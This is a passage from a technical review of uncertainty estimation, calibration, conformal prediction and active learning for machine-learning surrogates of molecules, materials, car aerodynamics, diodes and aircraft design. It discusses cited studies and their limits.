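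That last figure makes the ensemble look somewhat worse than it is. Mehdi and colleagues did not fit its threshold to known errors, whereas PROBE learned from millions of them. The threshold marked 50% of the molecules as unreliable when only 40% were, and one high enough to flag nothing would have classified 60% of the molecules correctly. But the ensemble also ordered the molecules poorly. The rank correlation between its spread and the error, which does not depend on a threshold, was only 0.229.

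The GRACE ensemble ranked its errors much better, but those tests compared force errors on individual atoms, whereas Mehdi and colleagues compared energy errors for whole molecules. The better ranking for forces is consistent with DP-GEN's choice of forces, though the potentials and the data also differ.

PROBE's answers are more dependable when its probability is close to 0 or 1. The table shows the effect of keeping only the answers, of either kind, whose probability reaches a cutoff.

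| Cutoff | Share of molecules with an answer | Correct answers | Mean error if "reliable", kcal/mol | Mean error if "unreliable", kcal/mol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (all) | 100% | 71.6% | 1.19 | 4.21 |
| 0.7 | 54.0% | 83.2% | 0.94 | 6.66 |
| 0.9 | 23.9% | 93.2% | 0.71 | 10.22 |
| 0.99 | 10.8% | 97.9% | 0.58 | 13.14 |

At a cutoff of 0.9, more than three quarters of the molecules get no answer. A gate that accepted only confident "reliable" answers would send most of its inputs to DFT.

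The same classifier design, without any tuning, did better on MACE-OFF23, a potential for drug-like molecules. It classified 80.5% of 50,195 test molecules correctly, compared with 52.7% for always choosing the more common label. Mehdi and colleagues suggest that this potential's richer features help, but the two tests also differ in their data and in the median error, which was 0.36 kcal/mol for MACE-OFF23.

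PROBE is an error network with a yes-or-no output, and it has the same weakness outside its training data. Mehdi and colleagues say that its performance degrades for chemical surroundings that are absent from the training set. They leave for future work training it on molecules of hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen and testing it on heavier elements, as well as extending it to crystals and forces. Their results therefore address the weak link between spread and error on familiar molecules, but the falling spread in stretched and compressed carbon still has no tested remedy. When they applied PROBE to 2.4 million biologically relevant molecules from another source, it labelled 82% of them reliable, but they had no reference energies to check the labels against.

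They also tried PROBE for choosing training data. Starting with 1 million molecules, they added another million in each of two rounds from a fixed pool of about 20 million. One version picked the molecules that PROBE rated least reliable, and the other picked those with the largest ensemble spread. With PROBE, the root-mean-square error on 13.6 million other molecules fell from 3.23 to 2.71 kcal/mol. With the ensemble, it fell from 3.03 to 2.82. PROBE's larger improvement may come partly from its higher starting error, because its version started from a single model and the other from the average of four. PROBE's final error was about 4% lower, and its version required retraining only one model per round instead of four. Mehdi and colleagues call the result suggestive, because they ran each version only once and included no version that picked molecules at random.

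## Materials property models: when uncertainty-driven data collection does not help

*When Active Learning Fails* (Dale, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared active learning with random choice on surrogates for materials properties. Most of the uncertainty-based rules tested did no better than random choice, and some did worse.

The surrogates predict formation energy, band gap, and the solubility of small molecules in water. Formation energy is the energy released or absorbed when a material forms from its pure elements, and band gap is the energy an electron needs before it can carry a current. DFT calculations supply the reference values for these two properties, and laboratory measurements supply them for solubility.

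Dale and colleagues used four kinds of model so that their results would not depend on one design. ALIGNN is a graph network that takes the arrangement of atoms in a crystal as input. Random forests and XGBoost both combine many decision trees, and here they take as input 273 numbers describing each material. The fourth model is a simple network that predicts solubility.

### Leaving out one element

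Dale and colleagues removed every compound containing one chosen element from a large database of DFT results and trained on the rest, which let them test models outside the training range against known answers. They chose fluorine because earlier work had found that ALIGNN fails on fluorine compounds if it has trained on none. They used iron as a control because ALIGNN still works on iron compounds when it has trained on none. They trained each model on about 57,000 compounds, then tested it on about 14,000 others without the removed element and on unfamiliar compounds that contained it (1,087 for fluorine or 817 for iron).

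| Property | Element left out | Mean error, familiar compounds | Mean error, compounds with that element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formation energy, eV/atom | Fluorine | 0.036 | 1.091 |
| Formation energy, eV/atom | Iron | 0.037 | 0.064 |
| Band gap, eV | Fluorine | 0.137 | 1.244 |
| Band gap, eV | Iron | 0.155 | 0.171 |

ALIGNN's error in formation energy was 30 times larger for fluorine compounds than for familiar ones, but less than twice as large for iron compounds. Its band gap predictions for iron compounds were less clearly successful than they appear in the table. The average error hardly rose, but R² was only 0.03, so the predictions were barely better than guessing the average band gap.

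For solubility, Dale and colleagues grouped 1,128 molecules by structure and treated the 56 outside the main group as unfamiliar. They reported an error of 1.77 on the training molecules and 0.06 on the familiar test molecules. A model almost never does 30 times better on new data than on its training data, so these figures may contain a mistake. The active-learning results cover only formation energy and band gap, not solubility.

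### Two sources of error bars, two ways to calibrate them

Dale and colleagues estimated ALIGNN's uncertainty in two ways. First, they trained an ensemble of five networks from different random seeds. Second, they took a single trained network and changed its weights along two directions, chosen using the curvature of the loss around the trained weights. They kept every altered network with a loss below 0.1 eV/atom, fitted a normal distribution to each weight across these networks, and drew many more networks from the distributions. They used the spread of the predictions as the uncertainty. For the tree models, they used the disagreement between a random forest and an XGBoost model as the uncertainty in the campaign.

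This method allowed a loss of up to about 30 times that of the original network, so its error bars were much wider than those from the five seeds. When the formation-energy models were trained without fluorine compounds, the wider bars came closer to covering the true values for those compounds, but they were wider than necessary for compounds like those in the training data. The five-seed bars were about the right width for compounds like those in the training data and too narrow for the fluorine compounds.

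They then calibrated the error bars on the familiar test compounds. The simpler method replaces each uncertainty σ with aσ + b and chooses a and b to minimise:

sum over compounds of [ ln(aσ + b)² + r²/(aσ + b)² ]

Here r is the error on a compound. The expression is twice the Gaussian loss described earlier, used to fit two numbers instead of a whole network. The other method trains a small network that takes a prediction and its uncertainty and returns a new uncertainty.

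For formation energy, the small network removed nearly all the miscalibration on familiar compounds, but the linear method carried over slightly better to fluorine compounds. The linear method failed for ALIGNN's band gaps because the errors did not follow a normal distribution. Calibration sometimes improved the error bars on familiar compounds and worsened them on unfamiliar ones, and sometimes did the reverse. *A Critical Examination of Active Learning Workflows in Materials Science* (Nair and Foppa, 2026) points out that calibration uses only labelled materials, so it cannot guarantee better error bars for the unlabelled pool, where active learning needs them.

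### The campaign against random choice

For the active-learning test, Dale and colleagues set aside a fifth of the unfamiliar compounds to measure the error. The rest formed the pool, about 870 fluorine or 650 iron compounds. They added the pool compounds with the highest uncertainty to the original training set, in amounts ranging from 5% of the pool to all of it, and retrained the model. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

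For fluorine compounds, the error in predicted formation energy fell from about 0.3 to 0.06 eV/atom over the campaign. Random choice matched or beat every uncertainty-based rule, with or without calibration, until the program had added 20% of the pool (about 170 compounds). The rules that used the altered networks did not beat random choice until about half the pool was in the training set, when few labels could still be saved. No rule beat random choice for the band gap of these compounds.

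The results for iron were slightly better. The five-seed ensemble beat random choice on formation energy throughout, but within the margin of error. On band gap, it was better on average, but the error bars overlapped. The tree models did no better than random choice on formation energy for either element. On the band gap of iron compounds, they beat random choice once 20% of the pool had been added.

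Dale and colleagues conclude that the data collection didn't help because of the model's error bars. They argue that an ensemble's spread may not capture what the model is missing about a new kind of material, and that calibration on familiar data can make this worse. The calibrated scores sometimes favoured compounds that appeared similar to the training data over those with higher model uncertainty. They suggest measuring uncertainty from the input features instead.

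Their experiment points to poor ranking by the uncertainty scores, a narrower problem than the uncalibrated uncertainty named in the study's title. A program that picks the highest scores uses only their order, so widening every error bar by the same factor would not change its choices. Linear calibration keeps the order whenever a is positive, so it cannot fix the ranking, and as expected its results closely followed the uncalibrated ones.

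The random baseline was also unusually strong because every compound in the pool contained the missing element, so random selection always labelled a compound from the right region. An ensemble might still help to find the fluorine compounds in a mixed pool, since its uncertainty was larger for them than for familiar compounds. Similarly, in the turbulence study, much of ADEPT's advantage disappeared once random sampling was limited to turbulent states.

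### Outliers, near-duplicates and noise

A query rule can have a reasonable uncertainty estimate and still select poor training data. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) found one reason by studying models that answer questions about photographs. Across five models and four data sets, a range of active-learning methods failed to beat random selection. The methods tended to select questions that the models could not learn to answer, such as those that require reading text in the picture or outside knowledge. The models stayed uncertain about these questions however many they trained on, so the methods kept selecting more of them. When Karamcheti and colleagues removed such questions from the pool, active learning needed fewer labels.

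Nair and Foppa describe a similar risk in materials science. Highly distorted structures look informative because the model predicts them badly, but they may have little in common with the materials that users care about. They recommend also checking whether a candidate is representative of the pool, physically valid and practical to label. The upper threshold in DP-GEN and the filter on the turbulence runs are examples of such checks.

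When the program selects several inputs before retraining, it can select near-duplicates. Uncertainty usually varies smoothly, so the neighbours of the highest-scoring input score almost as high, but they add little once the reference method has labelled one of them. Shoghi, Morand and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *Diversity-Aware Batch-Mode Active Learning for Efficient Sampling in Data-Driven Constitutive Modeling* for the yield surface of a metal, the boundary between stresses from which the metal springs back and stresses that deform it permanently. A stress has six components, so the program has to choose directions in a six-dimensional space.

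The method uses a committee of classifiers, each trained on a random 80% of the labelled data. The first direction in a batch is the one on which the committee disagrees most. Each later choice balances disagreement against similarity to the directions already in the batch, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 0.98 for directions 10 degrees apart and 0.5 for directions 60 degrees apart, so the rule discourages choosing directions 10 degrees apart much more strongly. The resulting surfaces were about as accurate as those from choosing one direction at a time, and they needed far fewer rounds of retraining. The reference method was a simple formula, so the benefit for a slow simulation has not yet been measured.

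Selecting points by total uncertainty favours noisy data. *Neural Active Learning on Heteroskedastic Distributions* (2022) gives a simple classification example in which one group of points has random labels and the rest have correct labels. Picking the points with the least confident predictions selects almost exclusively from the random group, and the classifier learns a poor boundary. Rules that select varied points avoid much of this problem because the noisy points have similar features.

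*CAAL* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for airborne particles. It predicts properties such as toxicity from routine measurements like temperature and pollutant concentrations. Air samples with the same routine measurements can contain different particles, so part of the scatter in these properties is irreducible. The rule for choosing new data gives an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty less weight where the predicted noise is high, on the grounds that the ensemble's disagreement is less trustworthy there. On the main data set, which came from detailed particle simulations, this raised R² by 9.6% with 45.6% fewer labels.

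Noise is unlikely to explain the fluorine results, because DFT gives nearly the same answer each time for the same crystal. Near-duplicates among the added compounds are a more plausible explanation. Even the smallest addition was 43 compounds chosen by score alone, and Dale and colleagues did not test a selection rule that favors varied compounds.

### A pool that is too small or too large

The risk of selecting near-duplicates depends on how many candidates the program scores. Ren, Lahrichi and colleagues (2023), in *Does Deep Active Learning Work in the Wild?*, studied this through the pool ratio, the number of candidates divided by the number the program selects. At a ratio of 1, the program takes every candidate, which is the same as choosing at random. At a very large ratio, it can fill the whole batch with candidates close to the highest-scoring one.

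Suppose a surrogate has one input between 0 and 10, its uncertainty has a single peak, and the program picks the two most uncertain candidates in each round. If the pool has 8 evenly spaced candidates (a pool-to-batch ratio of 4), those two are 1.25 apart. With 64 candidates (a ratio of 32), they are only 0.16 apart, so the second label adds little information.

Ren and colleagues tested 11 active-learning methods on eight regression problems with 1 to 14 inputs, including a robot arm, aerofoil noise and the light reflected by layered materials. Each run started with 80 randomly chosen labelled points and added 40 in each of 50 rounds, selected from a fresh random pool of 80 to 2,560 candidates. They ran every combination of method, problem and pool size five times and compared the error over the whole run with the error from random selection.

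Eight of the 11 methods did worse than random choice in at least some settings, and some often did. The table shows seven of the methods. Its middle column describes the robot-arm problem, where Ren and colleagues measured how far apart the inputs in each batch were.

| Method picks inputs with | Spacing within a batch as the pool grows | Ever worse than random? |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest distance from labelled inputs | rises | no |
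| Greatest distance in both input and predicted output | rises | no |
| High committee disagreement plus distance from labelled inputs | little change | no |
| High committee disagreement | falls | yes |
| High Monte Carlo dropout spread | falls | yes |
| High error predicted by a second network | falls | yes |
| Greatest expected change in the model's outputs | falls | yes |

All three methods that never lost use distance between inputs. One of them does not use the surrogate at all and always picks the candidate farthest from the existing data. The error network, by contrast, was among the clear failures on the robot arm, which is a reason to be wary of filling a batch by predicted error alone.

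A user cannot easily avoid the problem by choosing a good pool ratio. The best ratio differed between problems for every method, and finding it would require several trial campaigns, which would use up the labels that active learning is meant to save. Ratios in earlier studies ranged from 1 to 17,000. When Ren and colleagues gave each method the ratio that had most often been best for it, many methods still did worse than random selection on some problems.

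These results apply mainly to problems with few inputs, where a pool of a few thousand candidates is dense. ADEPT had a pool ratio of almost 300 before its classifier removed the stable states, and it still beat random sampling for most fluxes. It has 15 inputs, so even neighbours among its 300,000 candidates are far apart. Distance is also a less useful guide when there are many inputs. Nair and Foppa cite a benchmark on materials data in which methods that use the surrogate did better on average than methods that ignore it, though the latter can do better when labels are very scarce.

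Active learning works well on some problems of this kind. *Active Learning for Neural PDE Solvers* (Musekamp, Kalimuthu and colleagues, 2024) compared methods for choosing which differential equations to solve for a surrogate's training set. Active learning reduced the average error by up to 71% compared with random choice, and also reduced the worst errors considerably. Nair and Foppa describe a study in which models trained on 10% of a large database of calculated band gaps were about as accurate as models trained on much more of it. The database contains many similar materials, so a random sample wastes labels on redundant ones. But removing the redundant materials did not improve predictions outside the database's range, which was the aim of the fluorine campaign.

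### Choosing good data is a different task from estimating error

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) shows that a successful active-learning campaign is not reliable evidence that the uncertainty estimates behind it are meaningful, although Dale and colleagues treat it as such. Many uncertainty methods try to estimate regret, the amount by which the model's expected error at an input exceeds that of the best possible predictor. With squared error, this is the epistemic uncertainty that DEUP estimates, and for a deterministic reference method it is the whole error.

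Active learning rewards something else, the effect of a new label on the retrained model's error everywhere:

value of labelling x = current error − expected error after training with x and its label

Both errors are averages over all the inputs the model will be used on. Suppose one odd compound resembles nothing else and has an error of 2 eV, while 100 compounds that resemble each other each have an error of 0.3 eV. Even a perfect error estimate would rank the odd compound first, but labelling it can remove at most 2 eV of total error. Labelling one of the 100 would remove 20 eV if it reduced the error of all of them to 0.1 eV.

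Paplhám and colleagues tested this by choosing data according to the true regret, which is normally unknown. They used photographs that many people had labelled, so that the spread of the labels shows the best possible prediction. In one test, a regression problem, the models estimated how old a person looks. The training set started with 100 photographs and grew by 100 in each of ten rounds. The table gives the average error in years for four of the 14 uncertainty methods.

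| Uncertainty method | Random choice | Method's own epistemic estimate | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 6.32 | 6.09 | 6.12 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, half the units off | 6.38 | 6.14 | 6.28 |
| SNGP | 6.87 | 6.42 | 6.62 |
| Density of internal features (DDU) | 6.32 | 6.41 | 6.14 |

Choosing data by the true regret beat choosing at random for all 14 methods, but for 10 of them, choosing by the method's own epistemic or total uncertainty did even better. Choosing by an imperfect estimate can therefore yield better data than choosing by the quantity itself. The differences are small, often a few hundredths of a year, and the result depends on the training labels. When the models trained on one age per photograph instead of the full spread of guesses, the true regret beat the method's own epistemic estimate for 10 of the 14 methods.

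The pattern was much stronger in image classification. On seven data sets with several labels per image, choosing data by a standard uncertainty score from the same network worked better than choosing it by the true regret in 79 of 81 comparisons. Choosing by the true regret was about as good as choosing at random, or worse.

Which uncertainty method is best also depends on the test. On the classification data sets, the methods' rankings in active learning had almost no correlation with their rankings at identifying the regret (the median correlation was −0.06). Success at detecting unfamiliar images was an equally poor guide to identifying the regret. DDU had the best average score for recognising images from other data sets, but it came 14th out of 15 at identifying the regret when the networks trained on the full spread of labels.

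These tests used human judgements, which scatter much more than DFT results, so the numbers may not carry over to materials. The argument about the value of a label still applies, to failures as well as successes, so random choice could have matched the ensemble in the fluorine campaign even if the ensemble had ranked the errors correctly. The direct comparison with the true formation energies is better evidence against the ensemble's error bars, which were too narrow for most fluorine compounds.

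## Car bodies and aerofoils: error bars under a change of shape or flow

Engineers can check a surrogate's error bars only on car and aircraft shapes they have already simulated, but they need error bars most for new shapes. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable error bars are on new shapes. Given a car's surface, their main surrogate predicts the air pressure and the three components of air friction at every point. They trained it on 3,252 fastbacks, cars whose roof slopes down to the tail, then tested it on 100 new fastbacks, 100 notchbacks, which have a separate boot, and 100 estates, whose roof runs back to an upright tail.

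A second surrogate predicts the flow around an aerofoil, the cross-section of a wing. It is tested on angles of attack, the angles at which the air meets the wing, outside its training range. The 645 training cases have angles between about −2.5 and 12.5 degrees, and the 196 extrapolation cases lie up to 2.5 degrees beyond either end.

They compared three sources of error bars:

- A Gaussian-process head replaces the network's last layer, much as in the fusion classifier. It gives an epistemic variance that grows with distance from learned reference points in feature space. A small extra network adds a residual variance, the typical size of the misfit that remains after training.
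- An ensemble of five networks uses the spread of their predictions. Tangsali and colleagues tested it only on the cars.
- Monte Carlo dropout uses the spread of 20 runs of one network, which learns its own dropout rates during training.

### Rescaling the error bars

Before any correction, the 95% intervals on new fastbacks contained 90% of the true values for the Gaussian-process head, 68% for the ensemble and 51% for dropout. Epistemic uncertainty makes up only about a tenth of the Gaussian process's total standard deviation, so its better coverage comes almost entirely from the residual variance, which training had already fitted to the size of the errors.

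Post-hoc rescaling corrects the error bars after training and leaves the predictions unchanged. Engineers run the surrogate on held-out cases with known answers and compute one factor:

s = √[ average of (error / σ)² ]

The program multiplies every predicted standard deviation σ by a factor s, which is 3 if the errors are typically three times as large as σ. Tangsali and colleagues fitted one factor for each of the four outputs, using 100 fastbacks kept out of training and testing. The factors were 1.2–1.4 for the Gaussian process, 2.6–3.4 for the ensemble and 3.6–5.0 for dropout.

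| Coverage of 95% intervals | Fastbacks, before | Fastbacks, after | Notchbacks, after | Estates, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-process head | 90.0% | 94.9% | 92.7% | 91.1% |
| Ensemble | 68.1% | 95.4% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Dropout | 51.1% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 92.9% |

The ensemble's steady 94.7% is partly an effect of averaging. Its pressure error was 35% larger on estates than on fastbacks, but its pressure error bars were only 11% wider. The friction errors rose much less, and friction makes up three of the four outputs.

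### Why one factor cannot change which inputs look riskier

As with the linear calibration of the fluorine models, multiplying every error bar by the same positive factor keeps them in the same order, so rescaling cannot improve a ranking of designs or of points on a surface. (With a separate factor for each output, a score that averages several outputs can still change order slightly.)

The factor also cannot make error bars grow faster outside the training range. Suppose the errors are four times as large outside the range as inside, but the error bars are only 1.5 times as wide. If rescaling on familiar inputs makes the error bars inside equal to the standard deviation of the errors, the standard deviation outside is 4/1.5 = 2.67 times the error bar. A nominal 95% interval, which extends 1.96 error bars on each side, then covers only 1.96/2.67 = 0.73 standard deviations on each side and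 contains about 54% of the errors if they are Gaussian. Widening every error bar by a factor of 2.67 would restore 95% coverage outside the range, but would make the intervals inside 2.67 times too wide.

Tangsali and colleagues measure this effect with a growth ratio, the growth of the error bars divided by the growth of the error. It is 1.5/4 = 0.375 in the example. For pressure on estates it was 0.84 for the Gaussian process, 0.87 for dropout and 0.82 for the ensemble. The effect is mild even at 0.82, which would reduce the coverage of a 95% interval to about 89% if the errors were Gaussian.

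The error bars did worse on the aerofoils. Their growth ratios were 0.70 for the Gaussian process and 0.77 for dropout, and after rescaling, the typical error outside the training angles was 4.7 error bars for the Gaussian process and 2.0 for dropout. A ratio of 0.70 alone would give only about 1.4 error bars, so the errors probably grew most at points where the Gaussian process gave narrow bars. Dropout's error bars failed less, but its predictions were already poor, with an average error of 18% inside the training angles and 19% outside. The Gaussian process's average error rose from 8.5% to 15%, and a plain network's from 8% to 10%.

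### Whether to run the solver for a shape

An engineer needs one score per car to decide which shapes need a simulation. Tangsali and colleagues get this score by averaging the error bars over the whole surface. The table gives the AUC for separating unfamiliar cases from familiar ones with this score, where 0.5 is chance.

| Score | Notchbacks | Estates | Aerofoils outside the training angles |
|---|---|---|---|
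| Gaussian process, total | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Gaussian process, epistemic part | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Ensemble | 0.56 | 0.88 | not tested |
| Dropout | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

No method distinguished notchbacks from fastbacks. This did little harm, because the pressure error on notchbacks was only 4–5% higher, and a detector that flagged them all would have wasted a hundred solver runs. Estates, with errors 18–35% higher, were easier to detect, especially with the ensemble.

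An engineer with time for only a few solver runs also wants to use them on the worst predictions, whatever the body style. Tangsali and colleagues removed the most uncertain cars one by one, tracked the pressure error of those that remained, and compared the resulting curve with the one from removing cars in order of true error. The gap between the two curves, which is zero for a perfect ranking, was smallest for the Gaussian process on fastbacks (0.013, against 0.030 for the ensemble). On estates the Gaussian process had the largest gap (0.037, against 0.023), although several of these differences are within the margin of error. They describe the overall benefit as modest. So the ensemble's high AUC for estates doesn't make it much better at finding the worst estates.

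### Where on the surface to distrust the field

Within a single car, points with wider error bars tended to have larger errors. The rank correlation was 0.71–0.73 for the Gaussian process's total uncertainty, about 0.61 for its epistemic part, and 0.55–0.57 for the ensemble and dropout. These figures were nearly the same for fastbacks and estates. In one estate that Tangsali and colleagues show, all three methods gave wide error bars around the rear edge of the roof and the pillars beside it, where the pressure errors were largest.

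Dropout's raw 95% intervals missed about half of the true values, but its uncertainty map identified the doubtful regions about as well as the ensemble's did. Rescaling did not change which regions it ranked as most uncertain. An engineer could use the raw map to decide where to look, but would need the rescaled one to state a margin.

The ranking was much weaker in a third test, on simulated car crashes, where the surrogate predicts how far each part of the body moves when engineers vary the thickness of 33 components. The rank correlation was 0.35 for dropout and 0.21 for the Gaussian process. It was −0.10 for the Gaussian process's epistemic part, so predictions with higher epistemic uncertainty tended to have slightly smaller errors.

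### How far to trust the drag figure

Drag is a sum over the small cells of the car's surface:

drag = constant × Σ (cell area) × (pressure and friction along the direction of travel)

The error bar on this sum depends on whether errors in different cells cancel. If there are 10,000 equal cells, each with a typical error of 1, and the errors are independent, the error in the sum is typically 100, the square root of 10,000. If the errors are fully correlated, it is typically 10,000, even though the error bar on each cell is the same as before.

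Tangsali and colleagues computed the drag error bar in two ways. The first assumed that errors at different points were independent. The second calculated drag from each complete field that the ensemble or dropout produced and took the spread of the results. For the ensemble, the second error bar was 15–22 times as wide as the first, so its networks must differ by shifts that extend over large parts of the surface. For dropout, it was only about 1.1 times as wide, which suggests that the differences between runs mostly cancel. The Gaussian process gave an error bar for each point but no complete fields, so only the first calculation was possible.

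The wider error bar still did not show which cars had the worst drag predictions. Tangsali and colleagues found the relation between drag uncertainty and drag error too inconsistent to rank the methods by it. Part of the error may be a bias that is the same for every car, which a score that varies from car to car cannot rank. The average drag error was 6–10% on estates and 4–6% on fastbacks. The drag predictions were better for comparing designs, since the rank correlation between predicted and true drag was above 0.86 for every body style with the Gaussian process and dropout.

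Another option is to calibrate the predicted drag itself. Jia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Granularity Conformal Prediction for Reliable Neural-Operator Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates*, trained a network to predict a lower limit, a middle value and an upper limit for each car's drag. Its 90% intervals contained the true drag for only 82–84% of the test cars. They then corrected the intervals with two versions of conformal prediction, which raised the coverage to 88% and 94%. With only 50 test cars, both results are compatible with 90%.

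### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction turns errors on held-out cases into intervals without assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution. The simplest version has four steps:

1. The engineer runs the surrogate on n held-out cases, the calibration set, and records the size of each error.
2. The program sorts the errors from smallest to largest.
3. For 90% intervals, it takes the error in position k, where k is 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. Call this error q.
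4. For a new input, the interval runs from the prediction minus q to the prediction plus q.

With 99 calibration cases, k is 90. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its error is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the sorted errors, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th. In general, the coverage is at least the chosen level and exceeds it by at most 1/(n + 1). With fewer than nine calibration cases, k is larger than n, so there is no kth error and the interval has to be infinite.

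This guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) shows that the coverage obtained with one particular set follows a beta distribution. For 99 cases, its mean is 90% and its standard deviation is 3 percentage points, so an unlucky engineer could have 85% coverage without knowing it. The paper proposes a guarantee that applies to the single calibration set a user has.

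A car with thousands of surface points does not provide thousands of independent calibration errors, because errors at neighbouring points tend to be correlated. Jia and colleagues therefore also tried calibrating on one value per car, the 90th percentile of its scaled errors. This gave wider intervals than pooling all points, but fewer cars fell short of the coverage target.

The proof relies on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the new case with the calibration cases would not change the probabilities. A fastback from the same design study meets this condition, but an estate does not, because its error is more likely to fall near the top of the sorted list. The four steps do not detect this difference. The guarantee therefore holds within the calibration range but does not cover inputs beyond it.

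Many programs divide each error by the surrogate's own σ before sorting, so that the intervals are wider where σ is larger. The new interval is the prediction plus or minus q × σ. This also rescales σ, but the factor q comes from a sorted list instead of an average of squares, and the method has the same limits. In the example with fourfold errors and error bars 1.5 times as wide, the conformal interval would also cover 54% of the true values. Tangsali and colleagues did not test conformal methods, and all of Jia and colleagues' test cars came from the same family of shapes as the training cars.

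### Right on average, wrong in the corners

Coverage can also fail in part of the calibration range. If intervals cover 93% of the ordinary inputs, which make up 95% of the total, and only a third of the rest, overall coverage is still 90%. In the crash study, for example, the Gaussian process's 95% intervals, after rescaling, covered 93% of the displacements at 185 points in the driver and passenger areas. But in two of the seven test crashes, the structure rebounded strongly, and the errors were 3.5 times as large as in the other five, with error bars no wider. Both designs lay within the range of thicknesses used in training.

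Dubey, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates*, found this pattern in particle physics. Their surrogates predict scattering amplitudes, which determine how often a given collision outcome occurs at the Large Hadron Collider. High-energy collisions are rare in the training data. Standard conformal prediction gave the right coverage overall by scaling all the intervals by the same factor. This narrowed the intervals for the common low-energy collisions, which were too wide, but also those at high energy, which were already too narrow.

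Their remedy, FALCON, spends some extra reference calculations where the data are thin. For collisions that produce a Z boson and one gluon, it works as follows:

1. The program picks ten regions spaced evenly along the energy axis and runs the reference method on 100 new inputs in each.
2. It finds the conformal correction that each region needs on its own.
3. It interpolates between the ten corrections, which gives every input its own correction.
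4. It repeats the ordinary conformal step on 5,000 separate calibration inputs, with the local correction built into the score, which restores the overall guarantee.

The 68% intervals then had close to 68% coverage across the energy range, until there were too few test collisions to tell. The guarantee still applies only to overall coverage. Good local coverage depends on where the regions are and on the corrections varying smoothly between them. In a variant with no region above 1,100 GeV, coverage dropped beyond that energy.

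### Refusing to give an interval

A program can also give no interval where it has no errors from comparable cases. Kulkarni (2026), in *A physics-informed uncertainty-aware surrogate for p-n junction diodes*, built such a rule for a diode, an electronic component that lets current flow mainly in one direction. A depletion region, a layer with few mobile charges, surrounds the junction of the diode's two materials. The surrogate takes the diode's length, its doping (the concentration of added impurities) and the applied voltage. It predicts the state inside the diode, which Kulkarni uses to calculate five quantities, including the current.

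The errors depend strongly on the depleted fraction, the width of the depletion region divided by the length of the diode, which a formula gives without running the solver. For a new diode, the program therefore weights each calibration error by similarity:

weight = exp(−(difference in log₁₀ of depleted fraction)² / (2 × 0.2²))

A calibration case with the same depleted fraction has weight 1. If the fractions differ by a factor of 1.6, the weight is 0.61, and if they differ by a factor of 4, it is 0.01. The program then looks for the smallest error bar b that satisfies:

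(total weight of errors no larger than b) / (1 + total weight) ≥ 0.9

The 1 in the denominator represents the new diode, which the rule treats as if its error were infinite. The condition can be met only if the total weight is at least 9, so an unusual diode with few similar calibration cases gets no upper limit. Kulkarni's program then gives no interval at all. For the current, this happens when the depleted fraction is above about 7 or below about 0.003. (The formula can give a width greater than the diode's length.)

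The surrogate overestimated the current of one test diode, which had a depleted fraction of 8.7, by a factor of 2.7, and the program correctly gave no interval. Within the calibration range, the 90% intervals covered 90–92% of the true values for the five quantities on 246 new diodes. The range of predictions from the surrogate's six networks covered only 47–73%. An engineer can set a tolerance and accept only predictions with a narrower error bar. With a tolerance of 10%, the program accepted predictions for 85% of the measurable currents, and 98% of those predictions were within 10% of the solver's value.

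A refusal rule based on one quantity misses other kinds of extrapolation. Kulkarni also tested the surrogate at voltages above its training limit, which was at most 80% of the built-in potential, the voltage across the junction when none is applied. The median error of the current was 1.9% inside the training range, 25% between the training limit and the built-in potential, and 74% above the built-in potential. At 95% of the built-in potential, the depletion region is still about half as wide as at 80%, so many diodes would have a depleted fraction inside the calibrated range and would receive a finite but misleading interval. The coverage tests excluded these voltages, and a user would have to check the voltage separately.

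The calibration set is also large. Kulkarni trained the networks on 27 diodes and calibrated the intervals on 310, which took about 11 times as many solver runs. That many runs is practical for a one-dimensional diode, but for three-dimensional devices or whole cars the calibration set would have to be much smaller.

### A detector based on smoothness

*SmOOD* (Ben Braiek, Tfaily and colleagues, 2022) looks for unreliable surrogate predictions in aircraft design without using error bars. The equations behind the simulations mostly give smooth results, so a small change in a wing should cause a small change in performance. If a surrogate's output jumps when its input barely changes, the surrogate is probably wrong there.

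The surrogates tested with SmOOD take 15 design variables, such as the proportions of the wing and the thrust of the engines. Each predicts either the maximum take-off weight, the time to climb to cruising height, or the runway length needed for a take-off that the pilot can still abort safely. For each design, SmOOD adds small random changes to the inputs and records the mean and variance of the change in output, along with the overall size of the mean and of the variance of the network's slopes. A classifier learns from held-out designs which combinations of these numbers accompany large errors. The program sends the designs that the classifier flags to the simulation.

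| Quantity | Share of bad predictions caught | Share of flags that were correct | Reduction in error | Time for all test designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off weight | 91% | 72% | 47% | 2 min 38 s |
| Time to climb | 93% | 70% | 45% | 12 min 31 s |
| Runway length | 73% | 76% | 12% | 1 min 54 s |

Simulating all 1,960 test designs took almost three hours. The times in the table imply that the gate deferred about 1.5%, 7% and 1% of designs, close to the true shares of bad predictions, which is why it saved so much time. A Gaussian process trained on the same data was less helpful because its uncertainty was no higher on the designs it predicted badly.

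These tests of SmOOD (smoothness-based out-of-distribution detection) did not include a change of shape. Ben Braiek and colleagues drew the training and test designs with the same sampling method, and they count a design as out of distribution if the surrogate's error on it is unusually large. Far outside the training range, a ReLU network continues in a straight line, so its slope is constant and the variance of the slopes falls to zero. The other three numbers then depend only on how steep the line is, so a badly wrong prediction can look as smooth as a correct one. A correct prediction can also look rough where the true performance changes sharply with the design.

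Engineers at Bombardier, the aircraft maker that took part in the study, suggested saving the flagged designs and training the network on them after each round of optimisation. Ben Braiek and colleagues left this for later work.

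## Stellar collapse: a working detector that saved no time

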